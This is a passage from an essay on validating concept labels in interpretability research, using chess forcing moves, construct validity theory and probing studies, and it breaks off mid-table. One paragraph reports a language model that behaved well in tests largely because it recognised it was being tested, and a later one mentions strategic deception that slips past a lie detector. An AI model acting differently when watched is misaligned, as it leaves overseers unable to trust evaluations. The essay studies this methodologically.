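That ratio no longer holds when a move carries a threat. In {11 | {10 | −10}}, for example, Right can move to {10 | −10}, and Left then has to answer at once to get 10 instead of −10. With best play, the outcome is 11 if Left starts and 10 if Right does, so the pass test gives Left an urgency of 1. The temperature is also 1, but it rises to 10 after Right's move. A forcing move can therefore come from a part of the game that had little urgency. A researcher who wants to label forcing moves should measure the opponent's urgency after the move, not the mover's urgency before it.

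Dargad and colleagues use this component to show that the hottest component is not always the best place to play. They pair it with {10 | −10}, which has a temperature of 10, and have Right move first. If Right plays in the hotter component and gets −10, Left takes 11 in the other and wins by one. If Right plays in the cooler component, two copies of {10 | −10} remain, and Right wins by answering each of Left's moves with the mirror-image move in the other copy. Temperature is therefore only a proxy for urgency. It is also of limited use in chess, since few chess positions divide into independent components.

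### Threat scores in Gomoku and Go

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, defined forcing moves for two other board games, Go and Gomoku, in which the aim is to get five stones in a row. They wanted to know whether a network trained with tactical hints would still respond to threats once the hints were gone. The hints come from a program that gives each possible move a threat score:

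r = max(value of the best pattern the move creates, value of the best pattern it denies the opponent)

In Gomoku, five in a row scores 1,000, an open four (four in a row with both ends free) scores 200, a simple four (which the opponent can still block) scores 80, and an open three scores 40. A move belongs to the *forcing set* if it scores at least 200. In Go, a capture scores 1,000 and the rescue of a group from immediate capture scores 200, but each belongs to the forcing set only if it is the only move of its kind available. Li and colleagues explain that if a player could make either of two captures, singling one out "would fabricate an obligation the rules do not impose".

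They describe the forcing set as the moves whose omission loses immediately. That is close to what chess players call a forced move, rather than a forcing move, and the Gomoku scores show the difference. A simple four is about as clear a forcing move as Gomoku has, because the opponent must block at once, but it scores 80 and is left out of the set. The opponent's block, which denies a five in a row, scores 1,000 and is included. Lowering the cut-off to 80 would include simple fours, but all the reported experiments use the same scores and cut-off, so they do not show how much the results depend on this choice. In Go, all captures have the same value, so taking a single unimportant stone counts as forcing if no other capture is available.

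The set suits its purpose, since the researchers' main measure is how often a network makes a necessary defence. When tested without hints, networks trained with the forcing set made the necessary defence in 26.3 per cent of Gomoku positions, compared with 13.8 per cent for networks trained without hints. Li and colleagues make no claim about how the networks represent such concepts internally.

To avoid judging the networks by the rule that had trained them, the researchers scored the answers with a separate program that lists every correct move. They made sure that this list included every move in the forcing set, but it could also include others. On 39 of 1,500 Gomoku positions with unfamiliar patterns (2.6 per cent), the list contained a correct defence but the hint program found no forcing move. Rules that different people write for different purposes are likely to disagree more often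 than these two programs, which the same team designed to overlap.

### Four hard cases

The definitions differ most visibly on moves that have only some features of a forcing move. In the comparison below, the reply-count rule allows at most three legal replies, the gap rule requires a gap of 200 centipawns, and the pass test measures the opponent's urgency after the move.

- **Pointless check.** A queen gives check from a distance. The king has three equally safe squares, the opponent has no other legal replies, and nothing else changes.
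- **Quiet mate threat.** A queen moves without capturing or giving check and threatens mate next turn. The opponent has thirty legal replies, two of which stop the mate equally well.
- **Zugzwang.** This is the chess term for a position in which a player would be better off passing. White has a pawn on e4 and Black has only a king, on e7. White moves the king to e5. Black could draw by passing, but all five legal moves lose.
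- **Only move in a lost position.** White gives a check that leaves Black one legal reply. Black was lost before the check and is still lost after the reply.

| Case | Check, capture or threat | At most 3 replies | Gap of 200 | Players (a guess) | Pass test | Temperature (closest equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointless check | Forcing | Forcing | Not forcing | Mostly forcing | Undefined | None |
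| Quiet mate threat | Forcing | Not forcing | Not forcing | Forcing | Very urgent | Hot (above 0) |
| Zugzwang | Not forcing | Not forcing | Not forcing | Divided | Below zero | Cold (below 0) |
| Only move, lost position | Forcing | Forcing | Undefined | Divided | Undefined | None |

The gap rule labels none of these moves as forcing. This is plainly wrong for the mate threat, and the error arises because there is a second defence. If only one reply stopped the mate, the gap would be enormous and the label would change, although the threat would be the same. Counting the replies within 200 centipawns of the best would avoid this error, because only two of the thirty would qualify.

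The move-type rule identifies the mate threat correctly only because the mate is one move away. *When can the threat of a threat of mate in 1 justified?* analyzes a possible line in one of Tal's games, in which a quiet queen move to f6 prepares a bishop move to h6 and then mate on g7. According to the analysis, the threat is practically unstoppable. The Lichess program would not count it as a mating threat, because it checks only for mate in one.

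In the zugzwang position, the pass test correctly gives Black a large negative urgency, because Black would rather pass than move. But White's king move still leaves Black without a good reply, and some players would call that forcing. A researcher has to decide whether the concept includes zugzwang before choosing a rule, since the rules cannot settle it. Temperature also shows that moving is harmful, but it barely measures how harmful, because by Dargad and colleagues' definition it never falls below −1, however much a player loses by moving.

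When there is only one legal reply, there is no second-best move, so the gap rule's label depends on how the programmer handles the missing score. The same is true after checkmate. A paper may never mention this choice, but it would determine the label of every position in Hu and colleagues' set.

### When two rules disagree

The cases above were chosen to be difficult, so they do not show how often the rules would disagree in ordinary play. The following figures are invented, but they show how to measure it. Suppose that the move-type rule and the gap rule label the same 1,000 moves:

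| | Gap rule: forcing | Gap rule: not forcing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move-type rule: forcing | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Move-type rule: not forcing | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The rules agree on 740 moves, or 74 per cent. That sounds respectable, but both rules call most moves "not forcing", so they would often agree even if they were unrelated. By chance alone, both would mark 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent of moves as forcing and 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent as not forcing, which makes 62 per cent agreement. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

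κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. These two rules could not reach 1, because one marks more moves than the other. Even if the move-type rule marked all 200 moves that the gap rule marks, kappa would be about 0.74, which is well above the actual figure.

Suppose that one component of a chess network follows the move-type rule exactly. A researcher who uses only that rule will find a perfect match and may report that the component detects forcing moves. A second researcher, who uses only the gap rule, will find that the component agrees with the labels 74 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 80 per cent one would get by calling every move "not forcing". If the second researcher balances the data, as McGrath and colleagues did for their yes/no labels, the component will be right on 60 per cent of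 the forcing moves and 77.5 per cent of the others, or about 69 per cent overall. The second researcher might then report, from an equally correct measurement of the same component, that the network partly represents forcing moves.

A test that uses one rule therefore supports a claim only about that rule until another is tried. The most useful moves for comparing the rules are the 260 that only one rule marks. If the component responds to the 180 moves marked only by the move-type rule but not to the 80 marked only by the gap rule, it is tracking the type of move rather than how much a wrong reply worsens the position. A study cannot distinguish these possibilities using the 120 moves that both rules mark, and adding more such moves would not help.

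Agreement between the move-type rule and the gap rule also does not show that either is right. If the blundered queen happens to attack an undefended pawn, both rules label the blunder as forcing.

### Thresholds and engine depth

Even a single rule can produce different labels if its threshold changes. The 77-centipawn gap in Ding's game counts as forcing if the threshold is 50, but not if it is 200. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) models a threshold that depends on the player, who can identify the best move only if the gap exceeds that threshold. Beginners struggle to tell two moves apart even when the difference is a pawn or more, while experts notice much smaller differences.

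This fits the everyday idea that a forced reply is one the player can recognise as necessary, but it complicates research on networks such as Maia-3, which imitates players of a chosen strength. If the threshold changes with the chosen strength, the same move can count as forcing in the network's expert setting but not in its beginner setting. A difference between the two settings might then come from the labels rather than the network. Using one threshold for all strengths avoids this problem, but the label will then suit some strengths better than others.

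The look-ahead study set its thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles and choosing values that made the puzzles seem interesting. The researchers did not adjust the thresholds based on their interpretability results, so they cannot have picked values that favoured their conclusions. It is unclear how the findings would change if the small network had to give the opponent's reply a probability of 70 per cent instead of 50.

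The labels also depend on engine depth, which is roughly how many moves ahead the engine searches. *Finding Traps with Stockfish* looks for traps by searching for moves that seem good at low depth but turn out much worse at high depth. If the opponent's second-best reply falls into such a trap, a shallow search will rate the two best replies about equally and label the position "not forcing". A deeper search will find the trap, which widens the gap between the two replies and changes the label to "forcing". In other positions, a deeper search may find a hidden defence that closes the gap. The labels that change are concentrated in positions with hidden traps or defences, where strong and weak players are also most likely to disagree.

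Shallow searches are also less consistent. Hu and colleagues note that Stockfish at depth 10 can give different scores to equivalent positions, such as a position and its mirror image. They accepted pairs for their mirror and rotation sets if the scores differed by no more than 80 centipawns. If the engine misjudged two replies by 80 centipawns in opposite directions, the gap between them would be wrong by 160 centipawns, most of a 200-centipawn threshold. They cite later work that found the engine much more consistent when it searched more deeply.

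A deeper search is more reliable, but its labels may be further from what players mean by "forcing". If an engine finds a twenty-move defence against a move, it will label that move "not forcing" even if every human opponent would feel obliged to give up a piece.

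## Three views of what makes a proxy valid

More engine analysis cannot settle whether zugzwang counts as forcing, or whether an engine's evaluation should override a club player's sense of having to reply, because the answers depend on what makes a label correct. On one view, a label is correct if it follows the stated procedure. On another, it must relate to other measures as the concept should. On a third, the attribute it names must exist and cause the score. Each view has a counterpart in interpretability.

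### The procedure as the definition

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations scientists use to measure it, a position that became known as *operationalism*. The length of a table, for example, is what one finds by laying a ruler along it. An astronomer who calculates a distance from light signals performs different operations and so, strictly speaking, measures a different quantity with the same name. Bridgman had in mind the recent case of simultaneity. Physicists had used the concept for centuries without saying how to check whether two distant events happened at the same time, and Einstein then showed that observers in relative motion would disagree about it. Bridgman argued that if physicists had defined simultaneity by a procedure from the start, they would have had nothing to retract.

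For a chess study, the concept would be something like "a gap of at least 200 centipawns, according to Stockfish at depth 20". If a researcher reports that a probe predicts this label on 90 per cent of unseen positions, anyone can repeat the work and check the figure. A claim about "forcing moves" in general is harder to refute, because its author can always say that the failed test used the wrong kind of forcing move. McGrath and colleagues came close to operationalism when they defined a concept as any function of a position, so they did not have to debate what each concept meant.

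Operationalism runs into difficulty when two procedures share a name. In the invented comparison in the previous section, the move-type rule and the gap rule disagreed about 260 of 1,000 moves. A strict operationalist has to say that the rules measure two different concepts and that a finding about one is not evidence about the other. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss psychologists who wanted to merge two measures whenever both had the same properties. They reply that merging is safe only if the measures correlate so highly that neither contains reliable information the other lacks. Otherwise the researcher must either keep the measures separate or ask what they have in common, and asking what they have in common goes beyond operationalism.

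Few scientists treat every measurement method as defining a separate concept. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although the methods for measuring them do not overlap. By Bridgman's standard, this is close to using one word for two unrelated concepts. Cronbach and Meehl also mention hunger, which a psychologist could define as the time since an animal last ate. A theorist who thinks of hunger as a bodily need will reject this definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has used. The theorist already has an idea of hunger that the procedure can fail to match.

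### Proxy tasks

The nearest counterpart in interpretability is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The team explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now measures its progress by *proxy tasks*. A proxy task gives an objective result on today's models and stands in for a goal that researchers cannot yet test directly.

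In the post's main example, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, largely because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The long-term goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that difference in a current model.

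The team's best argument comes from its own experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it judged them by how accurately they could reconstruct activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but the team could not tell what a given score implied about the method's usefulness. It learned more by testing them on tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The reconstruction scores were exact and repeatable, so this experience also counts against relying on exactness and repeatability alone.

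Google DeepMind is therefore not strictly operationalist. It judges a proxy task by whether success would convince you that you had made progress towards the real goal. The post warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. A strict operationalist could not object to the benchmark, because on that view the benchmark defines lying. Seeing the problem requires an idea of deception that is independent of the benchmark. The post recommends testing on other kinds of data and looking regularly for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal. But this leaves open how to recognise a divergence, and the post describes verifying that the behaviour really reflects test awareness as a core difficulty.

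A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that measurable goals can displace the purpose they were meant to serve. According to the commenter, early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, but the field put that aside when deep learning offered more legible metrics. The commenter admits that it is easy to find support for such a story in hindsight.

### Meaning from a network of relations

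Cronbach and Meehl start with a psychological test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But it isn't enough to show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because a test of academic ambition might produce the same correlation. The anxiety interpretation would gain support if the test also correlated at 0.45 with how tense other students think the person is, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Ambition would become a less likely explanation if the test had almost no correlation with career aims or social class. The case for the anxiety interpretation rests on the whole pattern of results, since no single result is the standard against which to judge the test.

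Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws in which a construct occurs its *nomological network*. As Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, explains, "nomological" comes from Greek and means "lawful". The laws can be statistical, but some of them must concern things that people can observe. A small network for forcing moves might contain these statements:

- Opponents' replies vary less after a forcing move than after other moves.
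- Opponents who choose an unusual reply to a forcing move usually lose something by it.
- If one removes the threat and changes as little else as possible, the replies become more varied.
- Some forcing moves are bad moves.

A labelling rule gains support if its labels fit the network's predictions. A rule that marks only checks would probably satisfy the first statement, since a check restricts the legal replies, but do less well on the second. For instance, all three replies to the pointless check in the previous section were equally safe.

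When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the label, the theoretical network or the experiment. If almost every move marked by the gap rule turns out to be strong, the rule may be detecting strength, or forcing moves may be stronger than the theoretical network implies. Changing the network redefines the concept, and Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data before anyone publishes the new interpretation. Litman redefined the concept in this way by changing "fork" to "forcing". The later experiment with pawn forks supplied some fresh data, which counts against the new name, at least for the attention head that Litman ablated. A pawn that attacks a king gives check, so the move counts as forcing under most rules, yet removing the head barely affected the move's score.

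A network of relations can also justify trusting a measure over the judgement that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer, which people first had reason to trust because its readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. But it also gave more regular results than touch did, such as nearly constant melting points, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. People now trust a thermometer over their sense of touch. An engine's measure of forcing could likewise become more trusted than chess players' judgement, but it would first have to reveal comparable regularities, and none of the studies described so far has shown any.

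Validity in this sense is a matter of degree. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 36 per cent. The true share then seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

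### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl also write that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The educational psychologist Samuel Messick made this idea central in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026), Messick and Kane judge validity by whether evidence and stated assumptions justify what people infer from a score and how they use it. Messick also included the ethical consequences of using the score.

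With the gap rule, for example, a researcher might draw several inferences from the label "forcing":

| Inference | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The opponent's second-best reply is much worse than the best | A sufficiently accurate engine |
| A human opponent would feel obliged to give the best reply | The judgements or games of human players |
| A network that encodes the label uses it to choose moves | Experiments on the network |

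The same label can be valid for the inference about the engine's scores but invalid for the one about human opponents, so simply calling the label "valid" would hide the difference.

Critics such as the psychologist Denny Borsboom object that this makes validity very broad, because almost anything that affects a score's use can count for or against it. Freiesleben adds that the account does little to help work out what the construct is. A researcher can examine every inference from "forcing" to how human players behave and still have no definition of a forcing move. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network as well.

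### When the method outweighs the concept

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether a correlation comes from the concept or the measurement method. To build their *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, a researcher measures at least two concepts ("traits") with each of at least two methods.

Suppose that a researcher scores the same set of moves for how forcing they are and how good they are. An engine supplies one pair of scores. Its forcing score is the gap between the opponent's two best replies, and its score for a good move is the gap between that move and the next-best alternative. A panel of players supplies the other pair by rating each move from 1 to 10. The correlations, which are invented, are as follows:

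| | Forcing, engine | Good, engine | Forcing, players | Good, players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forcing, engine** | 0.90 | | | |
| **Good, engine** | 0.70 | 0.90 | | |
| **Forcing, players** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | |
| **Good, players** | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The values of 0.90 on the diagonal are reliabilities, obtained by repeating each measure with a fresh search or a new panel.

The engine's forcing score correlates at 0.70 with its score for a good move, which is supposed to be a different concept, but at only 0.60 with the players' ratings of forcing. The players' ratings show the same pattern. Without these higher correlations, the 0.60 would look like good convergent evidence. Players who are impressed by a move may rate it highly on both scales. The engine's two scores are both gaps between evaluations, so anything that spreads its evaluations further apart tends to raise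 both.

The matrix lets us compare the effects of concept and method. Measures that share neither correlate at 0.40, perhaps because strong moves are forcing more often than weak ones. Measures that share only a concept correlate at 0.60 and those that share only a method at 0.70, so in this example the method affects the correlation more than the difference between a forcing move and a good one does.

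Campbell and Fiske required two measures of the same concept to correlate well above zero, and more strongly than measures that share neither concept nor method. The correlation of 0.60 meets both requirements. They also required the correlation to exceed those between different concepts measured by the same method, which 0.60 does not. Their remaining requirement, that the concepts be related in the same pattern whatever the method, can be tested only with at least three concepts.

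A probe trained on this engine's forcing score could do well simply because the network represents how good a move is, as a network trained to choose moves probably does. Ruling this out would require experiments that hold move quality fixed. The matrix also shows that agreement between the gap rule and the pass test is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and a panel of players, because both rules rely on engine evaluations.

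### Networks for language models

Freiesleben argues that researchers who test language models for capabilities such as reasoning should set out a nomological network before designing a benchmark. He starts with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human cognitive abilities. It treats reasoning as a weighted combination of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism. Reasoning should also correlate with working memory, but not with emotional intelligence.

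Researchers would then build a test for each task and check that its items represent the task and that its scores agree with scores from other tests of the same task and predict the outcomes they are used to predict. They would combine the tests into a reasoning score and check whether its correlations across many models match those in the network. If models with very high reasoning scores had very poor working memory, as some studies suggest, either the benchmark or the network would need revision. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature.

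He prefers this approach to Messick's and Kane's because researchers still disagree about what "reasoning" means when applied to a language model, and building a network requires them to define it. He recognises that the theory was developed for humans and may not fit language models, but starting with it keeps the meaning of "reasoning" close to what readers will expect.

Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben thinks this kind of validation is easier with language models, since it is hard to test the same people on many constructs but easy to run another benchmark on the same model. The advantage may be smaller than it looks. Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so even unrelated capabilities may rise together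 across a leaderboard.

Interpretability researchers can calculate correlations across thousands of positions or sentences instead of a few dozen models, but they often lack a theory to compare the correlations with. They have no counterpart to the theory of cognitive abilities for predicting how forcing moves should relate to threats, sacrifices or the strength of the players, and the four statements given earlier are only a guess.

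### The attribute must cause the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a simpler standard in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). As Freiesleben reports it, a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer, for example, measures temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. Borsboom and colleagues argue that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size."

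A chess example shows why they may be right. A rule that marks every move to a square next to the enemy king might correlate well with forcing moves, because many checks land on such squares. But if somebody rearranged the other pieces so that the same move no longer forced anything, the rule would still mark it. Its labels do not depend on whether a move is forcing, however high the correlation in ordinary games.

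Freiesleben replies that causes produce correlations, so a measure that fits its network at least meets a necessary condition. This is usually true, but Cronbach and Meehl point out that two tests of the same attribute can correlate weakly if another attribute raises the score on one and lowers it on the other.

Freiesleben objects to the causal view mainly because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning rather than merely behave as if it did. He considers whether interpretability could supply the evidence by finding the parts of a network that produce the behaviour, but says researchers have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He also rejects the conclusion that we should stop attributing capabilities to models altogether, because people find such descriptions useful for predicting what a model will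 do.

Requiring the attribute to exist is less of a burden in interpretability than in benchmarking. If a benchmark researcher concludes that reasoning does not exist inside a model, the benchmark no longer measures anything, but an interpretability researcher who concludes that a chess network has no variable for forcing moves has still learned something about the network.

In Borsboom's causal view, a person's attribute causes a test score. In interpretability, the network replaces the person and a probe's output replaces the score. The probe calculates its output from the network's activations, so something in the activations always causes that output. It remains uncertain whether that something is the named concept, and whether the network uses it to produce its own output.

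### Pearl's causal hierarchy

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to such questions. Pearl arranges causal questions on three rungs, and evidence from a lower rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues use a language model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. The same distinctions apply to forcing moves:

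| Rung | Question | Experiment | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations go with the label? | Train a probe | The label is decodable from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change the output? | Replace or remove activations over many positions | The change affects moves in the positions tested |
| Counterfactual | Would this change have altered this particular output? | Work out what would have happened in one position | The network would have chosen another move here |

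By their standard, a successful probe does not show that the network "represents" forcing moves. Nor can a successful ablation establish that a component is the only mechanism for them, because other components might do the same job.

Some counterfactual claims about networks seem easier to establish than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They consider such claims exceptionally hard because one must know what to hold fixed while changing the variable. A patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and not take it, but a researcher can rerun Maia-3 on the same position with one attention head removed and see what the network would have produced without that head. Claims about the concept are harder, such as whether the network would have chosen a move if the move had not been forcing. Litman addresses a question of this kind by deleting queens, but removing a queen also changes who is winning and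 which other moves are good. There is no single correct version of the position in which the move stops being forcing and everything else stays the same.

The results of even the right kind of experiment may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues call a group of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish an *equivalence class*. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts alone can distinguish a feature for sentiment from one for topic. If every forcing move in a chess data set is a check, "forcing" and "check" belong to the same class. Joshi and colleagues compare this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

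Joshi and colleagues also direct this argument at Google DeepMind's approach. They argue that success on a proxy task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail at the real goal. They cite the poor results of sparse-autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data, the same kind of result that Google DeepMind offers as evidence for proxy tasks. Both sides agree that a proxy can mislead, but they disagree about whether researchers should first establish the conditions under which a result will carry over or simply test it on new data. Joshi and colleagues' mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions, such as enough variation in the data, that researchers must check in each case. They also acknowledge that recovering a feature uniquely does not prove that the model computes with it.

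In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues classified claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. Of 185 claims, 53.5 per cent had wording that could suggest a higher rung than the method had reached. Language models did most of the classification, and their agreement on the rung of each claim was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa.

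This figure also has a construct validity problem. The study used verbs as a proxy for the strength of a claim, and it placed "encodes" and "represents" on the counterfactual rung. It therefore counted an author who used "encodes" to mean "is decodable from" as making a much stronger claim. It did the same for an author who wrote "may encode", because hedging did not lower the rung. Excluding cases that depended only on conventional wording reduced the figure to 47.0 per cent. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readily readers could misunderstand a claim, not what its author meant or whether the finding is reliable. The verbs are a reasonable proxy under that narrower interpretation.

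### Where the views part

*Is decoding enough?* An operationalist can accept a probe's accuracy as complete evidence if the claim is only that this procedure can decode the label. Cronbach and Meehl would treat the result as one relation in the nomological network and ask whether the probe also follows related concepts, such as move quality. Supporters of the causal view want to know whether the model uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

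Supporters of the causal view come closest to holding that intervention is enough to validate a proxy, but an intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song immediately, while permanently damaging it disrupted the song only briefly. The immediate effect came partly from the disruption of other regions that depended on the silenced one. An intervention may also fail to settle which concept a component should be named after, as with the imagined component in the first section that computes only whether a move gives check. Cronbach and Meehl counted experimental interventions as evidence too, so on their view an ablation can support a name but cannot settle it alone.

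For an operationalist, the researcher fixes the meaning of a label by stating the procedure. For Cronbach and Meehl, public validation requires people to accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it measures something else. Similarly, a chess player who thinks that forcing moves include long-term threats can reject a validation based on checks and captures without disputing its numbers.

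On the causal view, the researcher has to find out what varies inside the network and then choose a word for it, though there may be no suitable word. For example, a variable in a chess network might respond to checks near the network's own king and to captures of heavy pieces, but to no other moves that players call forcing. Joshi and colleagues allow for structure that humans have no vocabulary for, and they warn against projecting familiar concepts onto it. A new name for such a variable would be more accurate than "forcing", but chess players wouldn't understand it until somebody explained which moves it covered.

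## Does accurate decoding show that the intended concept was measured?

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 1,000 chess moves, half of them forcing by some agreed standard:

| | Gives check | No check |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing | 450 | 50 |
| Not forcing | 50 | 450 |

"Gives check" agrees with "forcing" in 90 per cent of these cases, so a probe that detects only checks scores 90 per cent. A probe that tracks forcing moves but makes a random mistake on one move in ten would also score 90 per cent, so the overall score can't distinguish the two. On the 100 moves where the labels differ, however, the first probe scores 0 per cent and the second would score about 90 per cent.

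### Two perfect scores

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows that even a perfect score leaves the question open. Let *T* be 1 if the target concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Let *N* do the same for a *nuisance*, an attribute distinct from the target that may be correlated with it. With *a* between 0 and 1, compare two probe scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + aN

Klein measures decodability by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Under s₂, positive cases score 1 or 1 + *a*, and negative cases score 0 or *a*. Since *a* is less than 1, every positive case scores higher than every negative one, so s₁ and s₂ both have an AUROC of 1. But changing *N* while holding *T* fixed changes s₂ by *a* and leaves s₁ the same.

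Real scores are noisy, and noise can make the mixed score look better than the pure one. Suppose *N* matches *T* in 90 per cent of cases, and we draw one positive and one negative case at random. In 81 per cent of such pairs, *N* matches *T* in both cases, so the nuisance widens the gap between the scores from 1 to 1 + a. It narrows the gap to 1 − a in only 1 per cent of pairs and makes no difference in the rest. A probe trained for accuracy will therefore tend to rely partly on the nuisance, which will also raise its measured accuracy on a test set with the same correlation.

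### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed a different problem in an earlier paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They asked whether a probe finds linguistic structure in a network or just learns the task on its own. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a *control task*, in which they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

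A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy may have come from its greater ability to memorise. ELMo's layers also ranked differently by accuracy and by selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

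*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises the use of control tasks as that baseline. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same tag in every sentence. The best model for a control task therefore just memorises each word's tag, which makes the task unlike real language.

A control task helps rule out memorisation, but it cannot rule out that the probe is reading a nuisance variable, because nothing meaningful correlates with random labels (the random labels in the AlphaZero study had the same limitation). A probe that reads only checks would do badly on random labels and so appear highly selective for "forcing". *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far in saying high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

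Researchers can design control tasks to test for a specific nuisance variable. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe might succeed by detecting only position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. Position alone therefore cannot explain their success, though another nuisance variable still could.

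### Learning "horse" without horses

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe could do when none of its training images contained the target concept. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For "horse", they trained a standard probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They ran this probe on more images without horses until it had wrongly marked 50 as containing one. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from ordinary images without horses.

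The researchers trained the second probe on data with no horses, then tested it on real ones. Across all 148 concepts, probes of this kind averaged 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for standard probes. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the probes of this kind kept about three quarters of the standard probes' advantage over chance.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that standard probes also rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. The images they generated to show what the "car" probe responded to seemed to contain vegetation and stretches of road. They also found that the standard and false-positive probes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that are found in the same setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

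The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it was built in by using images that the first probe had scored highly as the second probe's positive examples. A false positive for "horse" might also be a cow, which has legs and a coat like a horse's. The experiment shows that a probe can reach respectable accuracy without examples of the concept, but it doesn't show how much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from the background.

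The paper proposes three measures of *concept alignment*, the degree to which a probe captures the intended concept:

- *Hard accuracy* is the probe's accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test image with a random one that does not contain the concept.
- The *segmentation score* is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline.
- *Augmentation robustness* measures how little the probe's score changes when the researchers mirror an image, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background.

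These are some of the results with 50 positive and 50 negative training images:

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
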